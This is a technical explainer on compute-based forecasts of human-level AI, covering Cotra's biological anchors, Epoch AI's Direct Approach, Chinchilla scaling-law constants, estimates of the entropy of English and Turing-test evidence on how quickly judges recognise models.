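# Compute-based forecasts of human-level AI since biological anchors

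## What a compute-based forecast calculates

A compute-based forecast estimates when AI will match human work, based on a measurable quantity, the amount of arithmetic used to make an AI model. The forecaster estimates how much arithmetic a sufficiently capable model would take, then works out the year some developer could pay for it. I. J. Good reasoned along similar lines in the 1960s, as did Hans Moravec in the 1990s. The current family of forecasting models began with a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

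Compute-based forecasts focus on computation ("compute"), although an AI model also depends on its data and its designers' ideas. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI and produced several of the best-known forecasts of this kind, gives a mostly historical reason in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. Nobody could have paid to train AlphaGo Zero or GPT-4 in 1980, and simple methods have repeatedly started to work only once computing became cheap enough. Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's report adds the practical reason that compute has a standard unit, unlike data and algorithms. Neither reason shows that compute will be the scarcest input. The calculation estimates the year in which the training becomes affordable. The AI could arrive later than that if good training data turns out to be scarcer than compute, or earlier if someone finds a cheaper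 route than training one enormous model.

### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. Training totals are so large that forecasters count them in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. Cotra estimated that training AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. Training Google's language model PaLM took roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

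A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a language model, a developer runs text through it in word-sized fragments called tokens, compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Training compute is the total FLOP this takes. For standard language models, it is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Inference compute is the FLOP needed to run the finished model, including any reasoning it does before it answers.

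The error has a name, loss, and an exact definition: the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 in natural logarithms. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, and a scaling law is a fitted formula for that fall. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, use the form that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the year before:

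$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. E never shrinks, because even a perfect predictor cannot be certain what a writer will put next. The rest of the loss, L − E, is the reducible loss. A developer who uses compute efficiently raises N and D at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

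A scaling law does not translate loss into ability. It may predict how much 10²⁸ FLOP will lower the loss, but nobody can tell from that amount whether the model can do an accountant's job. Barnett and Besiroglu tried to supply the translation, and their attempt grew into Epoch's Direct Approach.

Better algorithms also let a developer reach the same loss with fewer FLOP. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms since a stated base year. This gain is hard to measure, but suppose the best current methods need a tenth of the FLOP that 2020 methods needed for the same result. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then counts as 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms. Cotra instead left the supply of compute unadjusted and lowered the requirement each year as algorithms improved. The two conventions give the same date as long as the gain is counted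 only once.

The newest forecasting models add a measure of ability that does not depend on loss. METR (2026), a research group that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, reports a time horizon for each system, which is the length of task the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, however long the system takes. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. METR's suite now holds 228 tasks, up from 170, and the horizon has grown at a steady exponential rate across the models it has tested. A forecaster can therefore set a requirement as a task length and estimate how much effective compute corresponds to it.

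### Supply against requirement

Under all their detail, the models share one calculation. For any year t, the supply of effective compute for a single training run is

$$S(t) = \text{spending}(t) \times \text{FLOP per dollar}(t) \times \text{algorithmic gain}(t)$$

and the milestone arrives in the first year when S(t) reaches the requirement R. Both S and R are in effective FLOP, with the same base year.

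Epoch AI's framework article put the price of compute at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, so $100 million buys 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If algorithms have improved tenfold since the base year, that is equivalent to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with base-year algorithms. If the requirement were 10³⁰ FLOP, a figure chosen only for illustration, the developer would be short by a factor of 2,500, or 3.4 OOM.

How long the gap takes to close depends on the growth of supply. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, supply grows fifteenfold, which is about 1.2 OOM a year, and the gap closes in just under three years. In general the wait is

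$$\frac{\log_{10} R - \log_{10} S(\text{now})}{g}$$

where g is the growth of supply in OOM per year. The requirement enters only through its logarithm, and this makes the date less sensitive to it than one might fear. Raise the requirement a thousandfold and, at 1.2 OOM a year, the milestone slips by about two and a half years. The same thousandfold costs six years if supply grows by only 0.5 OOM a year. Cotra's own assumptions for the years after 2025 were slower still: spending doubles every two years, the price of compute halves every two and a half, and algorithms double in efficiency every two to three. Together these give about 0.4 OOM a year, and a thousandfold then costs between seven and eight years.

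An error in the estimated compute requirement shifts the forecast date much more when the compute supply is growing slowly than when it is growing fast. Fast growth cannot last indefinitely. Cotra capped spending on one training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest country and let the price of compute level off after six orders of magnitude of improvement. Once either limit is reached, closing the remaining gap takes much longer than dividing it by the earlier growth rate suggests.

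Nobody knows R, so most forecasters give it a probability distribution. The chance that the milestone has arrived by year t is the share of that distribution at or below S(t). For example, if supply reaches 10³³ FLOP in some year and a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that 10³³ FLOP or less is enough, the forecast is a 40% chance that the milestone has arrived by that year. The same calculation gives a probability for every year, which rises as supply grows.

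### What the biological anchors report did

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses biology to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that, if widely deployed, would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra reasoned that the human brain proves general intelligence is possible, so the computation that went into producing a brain should help estimate the computation needed to train a model with similar abilities. That computation can be counted in several ways, and she kept six as separate hypotheses, weighting each by how likely it was to describe the approach that works with the least computation. The lifetime anchor counts what one brain computes from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor counts everything that all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons. Three neural-network anchors assume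 a model that uses about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of human-speed thought, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and has around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. They extrapolate from existing networks how much training data the model would need. They differ in how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it, which might be one second or several years. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty. The genome anchor assumes a model that runs at the brain's speed but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

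| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | none given | 10% |

She also removed the lowest values, arguing that if a training run the size of AlphaStar's were enough, some company would already have done it and grown rich. The combined distribution still spans more than 20 OOM. Comparing it with her projection of compute supply gave about an 8% chance of TAI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Epoch AI's guide. She rounded the median to 2050.

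Later modellers answered two complaints in particular. The first, from Barnett and Besiroglu, was that a model that predicts only the arrival of human-level AI cannot be back-tested, so nobody can improve it by finding where it fails. This is mostly fair. Cotra did offer one check, that the AI models of 2020 ought to be a little more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and she judged that this did not obviously conflict with what people saw. But it is hard to say what result would have contradicted it. Forecasts based on loss or time horizon do predict a number for each existing system that can turn out to be wrong.

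The other complaint is about the supply side. In Cotra's calculation, hardware and algorithms improve at preset rates until they hit a ceiling, regardless of what AI can do by then. But AI that does a third of the work at an AI company should speed up the company's research, well before AI can do all the work. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model added this feedback loop. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), even partial automation in the model shortens the remaining time to human-level AI, possibly to a few years.

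### The choices a forecaster makes

Anyone who builds such a model has to make six choices, and forecasters who use the same formula can disagree on any of them.

- The milestone, meaning what the AI must be able to do.
- The requirement. Biology was Cotra's source; others use loss, task length or the measured speed-up of programmers.
- The supply: how fast spending, hardware and algorithms improve, and where each one stops.
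- The running cost. Training a capable model is of little use if nobody can afford to run enough copies. At the price above, a system that needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a common estimate for the brain, would cost about $9 an hour, and one that needed ten times as much would cost $90.
- Feedback from AI to its own progress. Epoch's GATE, an economic model, lets AI raise output across the whole economy, which in turn pays for more AI. METR leaves that loop out of its own forecasting model and keeps only the automation of AI research.
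- The treatment of uncertainty, whether a single best guess for each input or a distribution.

Compute-based forecasts predict different milestones, which readers often confuse. Cotra and Epoch's Direct Approach forecast TAI. Davidson forecasts AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and he estimates how long it will take to get there from AI that could do 20% of them. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is reached when the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts the milestone in its title, with a median late in 2032 if compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates.

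These dates are not interchangeable. People would still have to decide which experiments are worth running after an Automated Coder arrived. A company could automate 99% of its AI research while most of the world's offices carried on much as before, whereas TAI by definition requires effects as large as those of an industrial revolution. Small differences in wording can also shift the answers by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

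There is also no fixed interval between one kind of date and another. After American factories first adopted electric power, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector. Sarma and colleagues doubt that software will have the same lag, because a company can deliver it to everyone at once. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

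## Estimating the requirement from a language model's prediction error

Barnett and Besiroglu's Direct Approach estimates the compute requirement from a language model's loss, the prediction error that developers already measure during training, whereas Cotra estimated it from biology. As a model's loss falls, a judge has to read more of its writing to tell it from a person's. A forecaster can therefore decide how much text a capable model should be able to pass off as human, work out the loss this requires, and use a scaling law to convert that loss into training compute.

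### From loss to a length of text

Let p be the probabilities with which people produce each possible next word, and q the probabilities that the model assigns. The model's loss splits into two parts:

$$L = H(p) + D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The entropy H(p) is the E of the scaling law, the part of the loss that even a perfect predictor cannot remove. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra error the model makes because q differs from p, and it equals the reducible loss, L − E.

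Suppose a language has only two words, "yes" and "no". People say "yes" 80% of the time, and the model gives it a probability of 60%. Using natural logarithms, the entropy of the human text is 0.500 per word and the model's loss is 0.592, so the reducible loss is 0.092.

Suppose a judge sees a stream of these words and has to decide whether a person or the model produced it. The judge knows both sets of probabilities and starts at even odds. People say "yes" more often than the model does, so each "yes" multiplies the odds in favor of a person by 0.8/0.6, which adds 0.288 to their logarithm. Each "no" halves the odds, which subtracts 0.693. When a person is speaking, the logarithm therefore rises on average by 0.8 × 0.288 − 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.092 per word. This average is by definition the KL divergence, so it equals the reducible loss. If the judge stops at 90% confidence, when the odds reach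 9 to 1 in either direction, the logarithm has to move by ln 9, or 2.2. At 0.092 per word, that takes about 24 words on average.

Abraham Wald analysed this procedure, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945. No equally reliable test gets by with less text on average. For a judge who decides at odds of r to 1, the expected length is roughly

$$T \approx \frac{\ln r}{L - E}$$

so halving the reducible loss doubles the length of text the judge needs.

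This version makes two simplifications. First, it ignores that a judge who stops at 90% confidence is wrong a tenth of the time. Those cases lower the average evidence at the stopping point to 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76, so the true average length is about a fifth shorter. The full formula that Barnett and Besiroglu derive accounts for this. Second, the loss gives the rate at which evidence builds up when a person is writing, but the judge is reading the model's text, for which the rate in the toy language is 0.105 a word. The two rates converge as the model approaches human text, so the difference matters little near the target.

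Each word in real prose depends on the words before it, so the pieces of evidence are not independent. Barnett and Besiroglu handle this with a larger simplification, treating language as stationary and ergodic, which means that its statistics stay the same throughout and that one long enough sample represents the whole. Under that assumption, a standard theorem guarantees that the average evidence per token converges to the reducible loss. They concede that real language does not behave like this, since a word can depend on something arbitrarily far back.

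### Human judges

Human judges don't know the exact probability that a person or a model would write a given word next, so Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the average number of samples a given judge needs to reliably distinguish the model from a human expert doing the same task. A sample can be a token of text or a move in a game, and the judge may have tools and unlimited time. For example, a chess program might have a k-performance of 250 moves with a grandmaster as judge. Very few chess games last that long, so the grandmaster could rarely tell from one game whether the opponent was the program or another grandmaster.

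To get from the ideal judge to a human one, they divide the evidence in each token by a constant, the slowdown factor s:

$$\log(\text{new odds}) = \log(\text{old odds}) + \frac{\log(\text{evidence from this token})}{s}$$

A judge with a slowdown of 10 needs ten times as much text, or 240 words instead of 24 in the toy language. The same number also describes a judge who weighs evidence perfectly but notices only one clue in ten, because both judges gain evidence at the same average rate. The length that a model's text survives becomes

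$$T \approx \frac{s\,\ln r}{L - E}$$

Nobody had measured s when Barnett and Besiroglu wrote, and Epoch AI later used an internal poll with a median of about 53. The value of s may not be constant. If training removes the obvious blunders first, the remaining differences may be ones people rarely notice, and s would rise as models improve. A model trained with the same compute would then pass as human for longer than the formula gives.

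### Why passing for human should imply ability

To get from this theory of detection to a forecast of capable AI, Barnett and Besiroglu add the premise that indistinguishability implies competence. If a model's work contained errors that a human expert's work does not, a good enough judge could use those errors to identify the model. A model whose work such a judge cannot tell from the expert's must therefore be at least as competent as the expert over the length of text the judge has read. Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, relies on the same idea.

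Cryptographers reason in a similar way. An algorithm counts as a pseudorandom generator if no feasible test can tell its numbers from truly random ones. A post on the blog of MIT's Poggio Lab explains that such numbers are good enough for encryption or any other use, because a use that went worse with them would itself be a test that told them apart. The Direct Approach offers a weaker guarantee, since k-performance is an average for one kind of judge over a limited length and doesn't cover every feasible test. A model could write a page that no expert would question and still lose track of its argument by page 30, so a forecaster has to choose a length that suits the task.

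Imitating experts is sufficient to match their ability, but not necessary. A Go engine, for example, can play far better than any human and still be easy to recognise because it plays moves that no human would. The compute needed to imitate experts is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed to match them, since another method may reach the same ability with less.

Epoch AI calls this estimate a soft upper bound for a given set of parameter values. The true requirement could be higher if the chosen length is too short for the task or the scaling law fails at large scale. Epoch AI's researchers thought the bound was probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, provided that models which predict text token by token remained the dominant kind of AI. In the interactive version of their model, they reduced the distance between each requirement and 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in orders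 of magnitude, to five sevenths of its size, so a bound of 10³² FLOP became an estimate of 10³⁰. They gave no derivation for the fraction, so it is best read as a judgement about how loose the bound is.

### From length of text to training compute

The conversion to compute uses the scaling law from the previous section, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, with N parameters and D training tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, fitted the law to more than 400 training runs and obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Forecasters call the fitted law the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained to test the paper's conclusions.

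A developer with a compute budget C has to divide it between model size N and training tokens D, since C ≈ 6ND. A larger N shrinks the second term of the law but leaves compute for fewer tokens, which enlarges the third. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds the best compromise by replacing D with C/6N, differentiating with respect to N and setting the result to zero. The best N grows as C to the power β/(α+β), and the best D as C to the power α/(α+β). When α and β are close, N and D grow at about the same rate.

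If we substitute these values back into the law, both remaining terms shrink as the same power of compute, αβ/(α+β). With the published constants this is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or 0.154, and the reducible loss of a well-designed model is

$$L - E = \frac{1070}{C^{0.154}}$$

The exponent is very small. A tenfold increase in compute removes only about 30% of the reducible loss.

The page for Epoch AI's interactive model lists A as 306, but the DeepMind paper gives 406.4. This looks like a copying error. Using 306 lowers the 1070 in the formula only to about 943, but it cuts the compute needed for any given length of text by more than half.

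### A worked example

Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, put numbers through the whole chain. Combining the two formulas gives the number of tokens a model's text survives:

$$T \approx \frac{s\,\ln r}{1070}\,C^{0.154}$$

Liu took GPT-4's training compute as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a reducible loss of about 0.14. An ideal judge who decides once the odds reach 10 to 1 would then need about 17 tokens to recognise the model. With a slowdown of 10, a human judge would need about 170 tokens, or 150 words, which is shorter than a typical research paper's abstract.

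Epoch AI chose a whole scientific manuscript as its target because it considers research a task that would be transformative if AI could do it cheaply. It estimated that a typical manuscript is about 5,600 tokens long, based on an average of 8.4 pages in 2014. Liu used 4,000 words, or 4,800 tokens, for the length of a paper, which is 27 times the 150 words that GPT-4 could manage.

Solving the formula for compute inverts the exponent, and since 1/0.154 is about 6.5, the required compute rises as the 6.5th power of the length. Doubling the length takes about 90 times the compute, which Liu rounds to a rule of thumb that a hundredfold increase in compute doubles the survival time. A text ten times as long takes about 3 million times the compute. For the 27-fold increase to a full paper, the factor is about 2 billion, which puts the requirement near 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

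Barnett and Besiroglu describe the relationship between compute and k-performance as linear, which could mislead a reader who hasn't seen their chart. Both axes are logarithmic, so the straight line is a power law, with a slope of 0.154. If k-performance grew in proportion to compute, reaching the length of a paper would take only 27 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

Assuming that GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, Liu put the price of the paper-writing model at 2 × 10¹⁶ dollars, or about 200 years of world output, and inferred that the first human-level AI would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT. The $10 million looks low. At the price of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar given earlier, GPT-4's run would have cost about $50 million, and the larger run would cost more than 800 years of world output. But this calculation holds hardware prices and algorithms fixed, while a compute-based forecast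 lets them improve. The larger run needs 2 billion times GPT-4's compute, a gap of 9.3 OOM. If effective compute grew by 1.2 OOM a year, as in the example in the previous section, the gap would close in under eight years, although spending would probably hit its ceiling before then. Liu also says that better data or a better architecture could change the answer, and effective compute includes such improvements. His figure is a good argument against reaching human-level AI by spending alone, but whether scaling and better algorithms together could reach it depends on how fast both advance.

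The 6.5th power also magnifies every error in the other inputs. A judge who requires 99% confidence instead of 90% needs about twice as much text to identify the model. The same model can therefore pass as human for about twice as long, and the compute needed for a full paper falls about 120-fold. Replacing Liu's slowdown of 10 for human readers with Epoch AI's median of 53 lowers that compute about 50,000-fold.

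### How far the scaling law can be stretched

The law's constants matter just as much, and the published ones were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) did not have DeepMind's data, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* they read the loss of 240 training runs off the colours of the dots in a chart in the DeepMind paper and refitted the same formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

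They found two reasons for the difference. DeepMind's paper rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% because the exponent applies to numbers of around 10¹¹ tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best values, as one of DeepMind's lead authors later confirmed. The original constants imply that developers should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20, the ratio that its other two methods supported. The refitted constants also give about 20.

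With the refitted constants, the reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.178, so the required compute rises as the 5.6th power of the length. Liu's paper-length requirement drops from about 4 × 10³⁴ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. The table applies each set of constants with his other assumptions, a slowdown of 10 and odds of 10 to 1.

| Text that must pass as human | Compute with DeepMind's constants (FLOP, nearest power of ten) | Compute with refitted constants |
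|---|---|---|
| 170 tokens, a long paragraph | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 tokens, a short blog post | 10³⁰ | 10²⁸ |
| 4,800 tokens, a scientific paper | 10³⁵ | 10³² |
| 100,000 tokens, a book | 10⁴³ | 10⁴⁰ |

The estimates from the two sets of constants differ by one order of magnitude for a paragraph and by three or more for a book. The refitted column is more trustworthy, because Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published constants fit the original training runs poorly.

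For a paper of 4,800 tokens, the reducible loss has to fall to about 0.005. Besiroglu and colleagues give E, the irreducible loss, a standard error of 0.03, six times as large. A developer could measure a model's total loss very precisely and still not know whether it had reached the target, because the reducible loss is the total loss minus E. The calculation avoids this problem by extrapolating the other two terms and ignoring E, so it depends entirely on the shape of the fitted curve.

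That curve has to extend far beyond the data. In one of the experiments behind the fit, DeepMind's runs ranged from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a requirement of 10³² or more is over ten orders of magnitude beyond the largest of them. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the line of best results bends as models grow, so that small and larger models give different projections, and they left the matter for later work. The Chinchilla formula describes DeepMind's full set of runs well, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that when the formula was fitted to smaller runs and applied to larger ones, its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. The Direct Approach needs the formula for this kind of prediction, across a much larger gap. The result does not show whether the true requirement is higher or lower, but it is a good reason to distrust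 the last few rows of a table like the one above.

Another problem is that the forecast concerns scientific papers, but DeepMind trained its models mostly on web pages and books. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on computer code and on a separate collection of web text, and again found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. This supports the advice on how to divide a compute budget, but it doesn't show how quickly loss falls on scientific writing. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI describes its parameter values as highly speculative.

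### The tests the authors proposed

Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledged in 2023 that their method had not yet been tested empirically. They still saw it as an improvement on biological anchors, because experiments could narrow the estimates of its two most uncertain inputs, the required k-performance and the slowdown factor.

For k-performance they suggested starting with tic-tac-toe, chess and Go. A researcher would use the method to calculate how much compute human-level play requires, then compare that with the amount developers actually used to master each game. This might show whether the right target is the length of a single game or whether a judge should see several. The comparison could refute the method only if mastering a game had taken more compute than the calculated bound. If it had taken a millionth as much, the bound would still hold but be of little use for forecasting, and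 the comparison would show how loose it can be.

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a reading experiment to estimate the slowdown factor. Volunteers read a text written by either a person or a model, pressing a key to reveal each new word, and stop when they are 90% sure which wrote it. The experimenters reward speed and calibration, so that a volunteer who claims 90% confidence should be right about nine times in ten. Volunteers practise until they are good at the task. The slowdown factor is the average number of words they need divided by the number an ideal judge would need. Barnett and Besiroglu predicted that this ratio would stay roughly constant across different kinds of text. If it did not, a slowdown measured on today's models would be a poor guide to much better ones.

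Liu doubted that anyone could run the experiment as described. Calculating how quickly an ideal judge would decide requires the probability that the human source would produce each passage. A collection of human writing does not supply it, because most good sentences never appear there. Liu suggested replacing the human writer with a second language model, or with the same model set to make more random choices, so that experimenters would know both probabilities exactly. He also suggested turning the task into a betting game in which players pay a little pretend money for each extra character, then stop and divide their remaining money between the two possible sources. With the right price per character, Liu expected players to stop when the odds reached about 10 to 1, without having to report their confidence.

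## Whether lower prediction error shows human-level ability

The Direct Approach works only if E, the floor of the scaling law, is the entropy of human text. But E is fitted to one family of models and one collection of text, and the fitted curve will have some floor whatever the true entropy is. A reader raised this objection in a comment on Barnett's post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*. Barnett agreed that E is specific to an architecture and dataset, but replied that a broad enough family of models would approach the true entropy in the limit. He conceded that real models probably would not, partly because they can use only a limited stretch of preceding text.

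### The entropy of English

Other people have estimated the same quantity as E by other methods, usually in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Liu found that a token averages about 4.5 characters, so DeepMind's E of 1.69 per token converts to 0.54 bits per character for comparison. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text in 1951, and Thomas Cover and Roger King had them bet on it in 1978. Later researchers used compression programs, since a program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. The table gives some of the estimates Liu collected, with the refitted E added.

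| Method | Bits per character | Kind of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the next letter (Shannon, 1951) | 0.6 to 1.3 | range with a doubtful lower end |
| Betting on the next letter (Cover and King, 1978) | 1.3 | upper bound |
| Compressing Wikipedia, program size counted (2024) | 0.90 | upper bound |
| Compressing Wikipedia, program size ignored (2023) | 0.86 | upper bound |
| Compression extrapolated to an infinite codebook (2002) | 0.5 to 0.9 | extrapolation |
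| DeepMind's scaling law, E = 1.69 | 0.54 | extrapolation |
| Refitted scaling law, E = 1.82 | 0.58 | extrapolation |

Liu noticed that most of the estimates cluster around 0.8 and that the scaling law is the outlier. If 0.8 were right for DeepMind's training text, the entropy would be about 2.5 per token. The scaling law predicts a loss of only 1.83 for a model trained with GPT-4's compute. No predictor can have an average loss below the entropy of the text it predicts, so the two numbers cannot both be right. Using them together in the survival formula gives a negative reducible loss.

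The error is more likely to be in the 0.8 figure. Text can't be compressed, on average, to fewer bits than its entropy, so the compressed size is only an upper bound on the entropy. *LLMZip* (2023) applies the same reasoning to a language model's loss. These upper bounds have fallen as predictors improved, from 1.75 bits in 1992 to 1.46 in 2002 and 0.86 in 2023, although the last figure is for Wikipedia files full of repetitive markup. The conversion from tokens is also shaky. Liu found that it depends heavily on how well the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, suits the dataset. With a different model and text, *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) measured 2.56 per token, or roughly one bit per character.

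More recent work suggests that the entropy could be lower than E. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how well four open language models predicted web text when given longer and longer stretches of it. Shannon had thought the uncertainty levelled off after about 100 characters, but in these models it was still falling at 10,000, with no sign of a plateau. On one explanation they consider, the remaining uncertainty must be under half a bit per character, and on another it shrinks towards zero in long enough text.

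This would be a bigger problem for the Direct Approach than the 0.8 figure. Half a bit per character is 1.56 per token, which is 0.13 below DeepMind's E. If that were the entropy of the training text, a model obeying DeepMind's law would stay at least 0.13 above it no matter how much compute was used to train it. An ideal judge could always recognise such a model within about 18 tokens, and a judge 53 times slower could do so within about 940, a fifth of the length of a scientific paper. The method would then give no finite compute requirement for writing a paper. The 0.13 gap is only illustrative, because the texts and tokenizers behind these figures differ.

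Even a much smaller error in E would matter at paper length, and the data from training runs cannot settle E that precisely. In an April 2023 review of Barnett and Besiroglu's report, the forecaster Nuño Sempere called E a dangling parameter, since a researcher can estimate it only by estimating all the others too. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the law in the standard way to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest run in each set, the resulting curves differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the compute needed for a given loss. The Direct Approach extrapolates much further than that. DeepMind's advice on how to split a compute budget between model size and training text has held up better, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* confirms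 it, but that advice does not determine E.

### How quickly people recognise a model

In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, the slowdown factor has a median of 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290. Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective number in the model, because it had no reliable data on trained judges. Barnett suggested that readers could estimate it from their own impression of Chinchilla. On his chart, a reader who thinks Chinchilla can reason coherently for the length of a tweet but not of a short blog post would pick a slowdown between 10 and 50.

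Liu got a lower figure from "Human or Not?", a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. By his count, a partner wrote 30 to 50 tokens and players guessed right 60% to 70% of the time. Odds of 6 to 4 or 7 to 3 correspond to 0.4 to 0.85 units of evidence on a logarithmic scale, or 0.01 to 0.03 per token. An ideal judge facing GPT-4 would gather about 0.14 per token, so the slowdown for human players is between 5 and 14. The estimate is rough because the game used several bots and Liu had a usable compute estimate only for GPT-4. Even within his range, the compute required for a given length of text varies about 800-fold.

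Later Turing tests cast doubt on whether the slowdown is constant. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), students and paid online participants chatted for up to five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time, then said which was the person. The median length of the 1,023 games analysed was eight messages. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to act as an introverted young person who used slang, and 36% of the time when it was given only a minimal instruction. The model's weights, and so its loss on ordinary text, were the same in both cases.

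The slowdown formula cannot produce the 73%. Under it, a human judge updates in the same direction as an ideal one, only more slowly, so with little text the judge should do slightly better than guessing. These judges did much worse than guessing. Sempere's (2023) *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* comes closer to this result. He suspected that people have an error rate as well as, or instead of, a slowdown, and sometimes take evidence for one side as evidence for the other. He added that a judge who knew about the slowdown could correct for it and update faster.

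It is less clear whether more text helps the judge. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, ran the three-player game with no time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for the person. Participants took more than five minutes, longer than most earlier tests allowed. This fits the Direct Approach, in which evidence accumulates with length. In a Finnish test with 36 games, though, judges gave repeated verdicts during play and were right 37% of the time and wrong 39%. Their final verdicts were scarcely better, with 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) counts this as a pass for the model. With so few games, a modest improvement in the final verdicts could easily go undetected.

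Barnett and Besiroglu can fairly reply to most of this that their judge is a trained expert who may have tools and unlimited time, unlike students making small talk. In Jones and Bergen's games, 61% of conversations included small talk, and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) likewise objects that short, restricted chats hide weaknesses that a freer conversation would expose. This reply defends the definition of k-performance, but it also means that no experiment so far has measured the slowdown for an expert reading technical work, which is the value the forecast needs.

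Passing as human in a short chat is also weak evidence of competence at work. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Our latest work* that it had given six models real tasks from its own staff's work. The models included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index of AI capabilities. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### What an average can hide

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in a proof or a program are routine. Suppose a 2,000-token program contains ten tokens that must all be right for it to work, such as the direction of a comparison. One model gives the right choice a probability of 99% each time, and another gives it 50%. The first gets all ten right about 90% of the time, and the second about once in a thousand attempts. Their average losses differ by only 0.003, while GPT-4's reducible loss is 0.14 under DeepMind's scaling law.

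The same arithmetic applies to the Direct Approach's own target. With Liu's slowdown of 10 and odds of 10 to 1, a model passes at paper length if its divergence from human writing totals no more than 23 over the whole text. Each choice that a human expert would always get right and the model gets right half the time adds 0.69 to that total. The model could therefore face 33 such choices in a paper and still meet the target, even though it would almost never produce a correct paper.

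An expert would probably catch errors like that long before the end, and Barnett and Besiroglu could reply that such a model has not passed. That is true, but the slowdown for this kind of error is then close to 1 rather than 10, so the slowdown depends on which errors remain as well as on their average size. Sempere raised a similar case, a model whose output is nearly perfect except for rare and obvious tells, like the malformed hands in AI-generated pictures, but didn't expect it to distort the estimate much.

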